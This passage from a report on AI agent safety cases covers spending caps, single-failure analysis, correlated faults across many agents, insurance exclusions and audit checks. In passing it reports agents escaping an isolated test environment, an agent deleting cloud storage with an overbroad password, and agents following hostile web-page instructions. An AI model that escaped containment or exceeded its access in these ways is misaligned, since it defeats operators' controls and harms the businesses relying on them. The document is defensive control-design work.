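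The company can give similar figures for the purchasing agent's payments. If monitoring works and staff stop the agent within an hour, it can spend at most $2,000, because the hour may include midnight, when the payment limit resets. If nobody responds, it can spend $4,000 before its access expires. The company should also give a figure for the case where the payment limit itself fails. If the agent pays from a separate account that holds $10,000 and has no overdraft, that figure is $10,000. The account balance serves the same purpose as the fire wall, since it still limits the loss when everything else has failed.

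The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission specifies accidents in advance, called design-basis accidents, that a nuclear plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect the public. Its rules for emergency cooling in water-cooled reactors require an analysis of pipe breaks up to the complete severance of the largest pipe in the cooling system. The fuel's metal casing must stay below 2,200°F, and the cooling must still work if one of its components fails.

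A design-basis accident is usable because everyone knows which events it includes and what counts as surviving them, but worse accidents are possible. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan was prepared for a tsunami of about six metres when one of roughly 14 metres flooded it in March 2011.

The single-failure rule is worth applying to agents, by assuming that the model is hostile and one control has failed. If the payment limit fails, the account balance still caps the loss. But if the database stops checking the value of orders, the agent can enter 80 orders of any size, and the $16,000 figure no longer holds. The company could fix this by having its accounts software separately refuse any invoice above $200 that no clerk has approved.

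The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, sorts hazards into broad severity classes rather than giving each an exact maximum. A hazard is catastrophic if it could cause a loss of $10 million or more, critical from $1 million, marginal from $100,000, and negligible below that. Death, injury and environmental damage can also put a hazard in a higher class, whatever the financial loss. The standard then combines the severity class with an estimate of probability.

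These classes are usable because they require only a rough estimate. A company that can't decide whether a mistaken contract would cost $30,000 or $60,000 can still put it in the lowest class. But the estimate needs an upper limit, and there isn't one for an e-mail that could accept a contract of any size.

### Adding up the caps of many agents

Ten thousand agents, each with a modest limit of $1,000 a day, can together spend $10 million a day. Over 72 hours, at $4,000 each, they can spend $40 million, which is well into the military standard's catastrophic class.

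An operator may object that 10,000 agents will never all fail together. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day and wastes its full $1,000 when it does. If the failures are independent, an average of ten agents fail per day, and on 999 days in 1,000 no more than 21 do. The operator might then call $21,000 a realistic daily maximum.

Now suppose all the agents share one model, and the 0.1% is the chance of a fault that affects every one of them. The average loss is still $10,000 a day, but on one day in 1,000 the operator loses $10 million. Even if the chance of a shared fault is 0.01% a day, there is about a 17% chance of at least one such day in five years.

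Shared faults have several possible causes. One is a supplier's update to the model. Aldridge and Krawciw warn that such an update may not set off any single alert in a trading system, because no component is broken. In their simulation of two trading agents, crowding into similar trades raised the risk of a joint drawdown (a fall in both portfolios) from 39.2% to 79.3%. The data are synthetic, so the result illustrates the mechanism but does not measure it in real markets. Aldridge and Krawciw also cite research in which trading agents learned to coordinate without instruction or agreement. Buying models from two suppliers would help against a bad update from one, but both models might still follow the same hostile instructions on a web page.

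A safety case should therefore multiply the limit per agent by the number of agents, unless something enforces a lower total. If the agents normally spend $50 a day each, the operator could set a shared limit of $750,000 a day. This leaves room for the usual $500,000 and cuts the maximum by more than 90%. The operator could also give each update to 100 agents first, so that a fault in the update can waste at most $100,000 a day until the others receive it. IMDA recommends gradual rollouts, and warns of "agent sprawl", in which an organisation creates agents without any central record of them. Without that record, the operator may not know how many agents to multiply the limit by.

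### What insurers covered and excluded in 2026

An insurer also needs a maximum for what it might pay, and sets it by writing a limit into the policy. If the policy pays at most $1 million for a claim and the agent causes $5 million of damage, the insurer pays $1 million, and the company or the people harmed bear the other $4 million.

In 2026 insurers were also preparing to exclude AI losses altogether. That January, the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the analytics company Verisk that writes standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's summary of them. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a company's general liability cover. Another removes only personal and advertising injury,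 and the third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work.

If the purchasing agent bought an advertisement that falsely accused a competitor of selling dangerous parts, the competitor's claim could fall under either of the first two. In any case, general liability insurance covers claims by other people, so it would not normally refund the agent's wasted payments.

The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. It excludes claims over the use or development of AI, and over a policyholder's failure to notice that a third party's content came from AI.

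It is unclear how many insurers will use these exclusions. Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write the three standard ones, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects insurers to adopt them quickly in most kinds of policy, but thinks some may charge an extra premium for the risk instead of excluding it. No leading court case yet shows how judges will read the wording.

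Some older policies may cover AI losses because they don't mention AI. The law firm Jones Day (2026) suggests that cyber or property insurance may pay when an AI failure interrupts a business, which might include the workshop's idle machine. Another law firm, Fenwick, says insurers are now replacing this ambiguity with explicit terms, which more often exclude AI losses than cover them.

As Verisk summarizes them, the standard exclusions depend on whether generative AI caused the loss, with no exception for agents with spending limits. The workshop therefore can't assume that its argument for the $20,280 figure will preserve its insurance cover. The argument might still help with an insurer willing to price the risk, because it separates losses that have a maximum from those that don't.

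### Whether official guidance accepts caps as proof

In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top ten risks for applications built on language models. It lists "unbounded consumption" (excessive use of resources), which spending caps and call limits mainly address, separately from "excessive agency" (excessive power to act). SC Media reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth and that excessive agency is third. OWASP also warns that every request can stay within its budget while the total across many sessions reaches hundreds of dollars.

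AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends setting separate budgets for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day, and having a control outside the agent check them before every call. It also recommends slowing an agent as it nears its daily budget and stopping sessions that run out of control. The stated aim is to keep costs bounded, and the guidance does not address other harm.

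IMDA comes closest to discussing a safety case, since it tells organisations to "bound risks through design". It prefers fixed rules enforced by the system to instructions in a prompt, and lists rate limits among the controls for a running agent. But it judges how bad a failure could be by what the agent can reach, whether the agent can change data, and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. It includes a contract among its examples of actions that are hard to reverse.

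American guidance is less advanced. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, announced an initiative on agents in February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists it as under deliberation. The law firm Pillsbury thinks the initiative could lead to guidance that influences purchasing rules and regulators' expectations.

The centre also asked for comments on agent security. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists a deterministic enforcement layer among the most frequent requests. Anthropic and Microsoft objected that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. A cap doesn't resolve this, because an authorised agent can still cause harm while staying within it.

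None of this guidance treats a cap as proof that total harm is bounded. Huang and Zhou make a stronger claim, that a sandbox "guarantees bounded damage", to explain why OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI can offer a mode that works without asking for approval. Their claim has some merit. If the sandbox holds and the agent can write only to one project folder, the most it can destroy on that computer is that folder, and a backup makes even that loss small.

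But the paper classifies agent designs. Huang and Zhou check that their categories fit four kinds of work, including lending and medical triage, but do not test whether any sandbox can contain an agent. OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated test environment in July 2026. Developers also move code out of a coding sandbox legitimately when they accept an agent's work and install it on a live system. A security hole in that code could expose every customer's data even though the sandbox had worked perfectly.

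Brooker also argues for a box around the agent, but adds in a footnote that the tools inside it must not let the agent cause unexpected side effects. He thinks cloud services already meet much of this condition because their designers assume that customers may be hostile and restrict access accordingly. The PocketOS deletion is evidence against relying on those restrictions, since the agent used a cloud password whose owner did not know it could delete storage. A developer could defend the claim that the agent can't alter files outside the project folder while the sandbox holds, which is narrower than Huang and Zhou's claim.

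### What an auditor should ask for

A settings page shows what the company intended, so an auditor of the purchasing agent should ask for evidence that the limits work:

- a list of every tool, password and network route the agent can use, made by searching the system as well as asking the developers
- a refused request for each limit, sent from the agent's own account
- a test in which several payments arrive together when only $1 of the daily limit remains
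- proof that this test fails when somebody removes the enforcement code
- a drill in which nobody responds and every form of access still expires on time
- the highest value each limit can reach, and the names of the people who can raise it
- a successful restoration of the orders database from a backup
- the restriction on the agent's authority, signed by all eight suppliers
- records of tool calls that the agent can't edit

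IMDA also recommends trying forbidden actions before deploying an agent. It suggests measuring how often human reviewers reject or change the agent's proposals and how long they take. If the workshop's reviewer approves every e-mail within two seconds, the review is weak evidence that no e-mail contains a contract.

The auditor should also ask which changes would make the figure out of date.

| Change | Effect on the $20,280 |
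|---|---|
| The daily payment limit rises to $5,000 | It becomes $36,280 |
| Access lasts a week instead of 72 hours | It becomes $40,560, because a week can touch eight dates |
| The company runs ten agents with separate limits | It becomes $202,800 |
| Suppliers raise prices by 30% and the database keeps the old price list | It becomes $25,080, because a $200 order now costs $260 |
| The agent gets a tool for issuing refunds | There is no total until the new channel has its own limit |

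Lower prices for model use would not change the $20,280 figure. But if the company had also argued that $20 was too little to pay for a long attack on its network, it would have to retest that claim.

A new model needs a similar check. The dollar limits apply to any model, but a more capable one may find a password or a network route that the old one missed, or write e-mails that reviewers are more likely to approve. IMDA proposes a light review for small changes to a prompt and a full one for a new model or greater autonomy. AWS recommends a review before developers add expensive tools, upgrade models or give agents more autonomy, but that review is meant to catch higher costs, so a free tool that deletes files might pass it.

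The company can enforce the review by making the agent's access depend on it. When the auditor approves the figure, the system records the model version, the list of tools, the limits and the number of agents. If any of these has changed when the agent's access is due for renewal, the system blocks renewal until somebody has recalculated the figure and repeated the tests.
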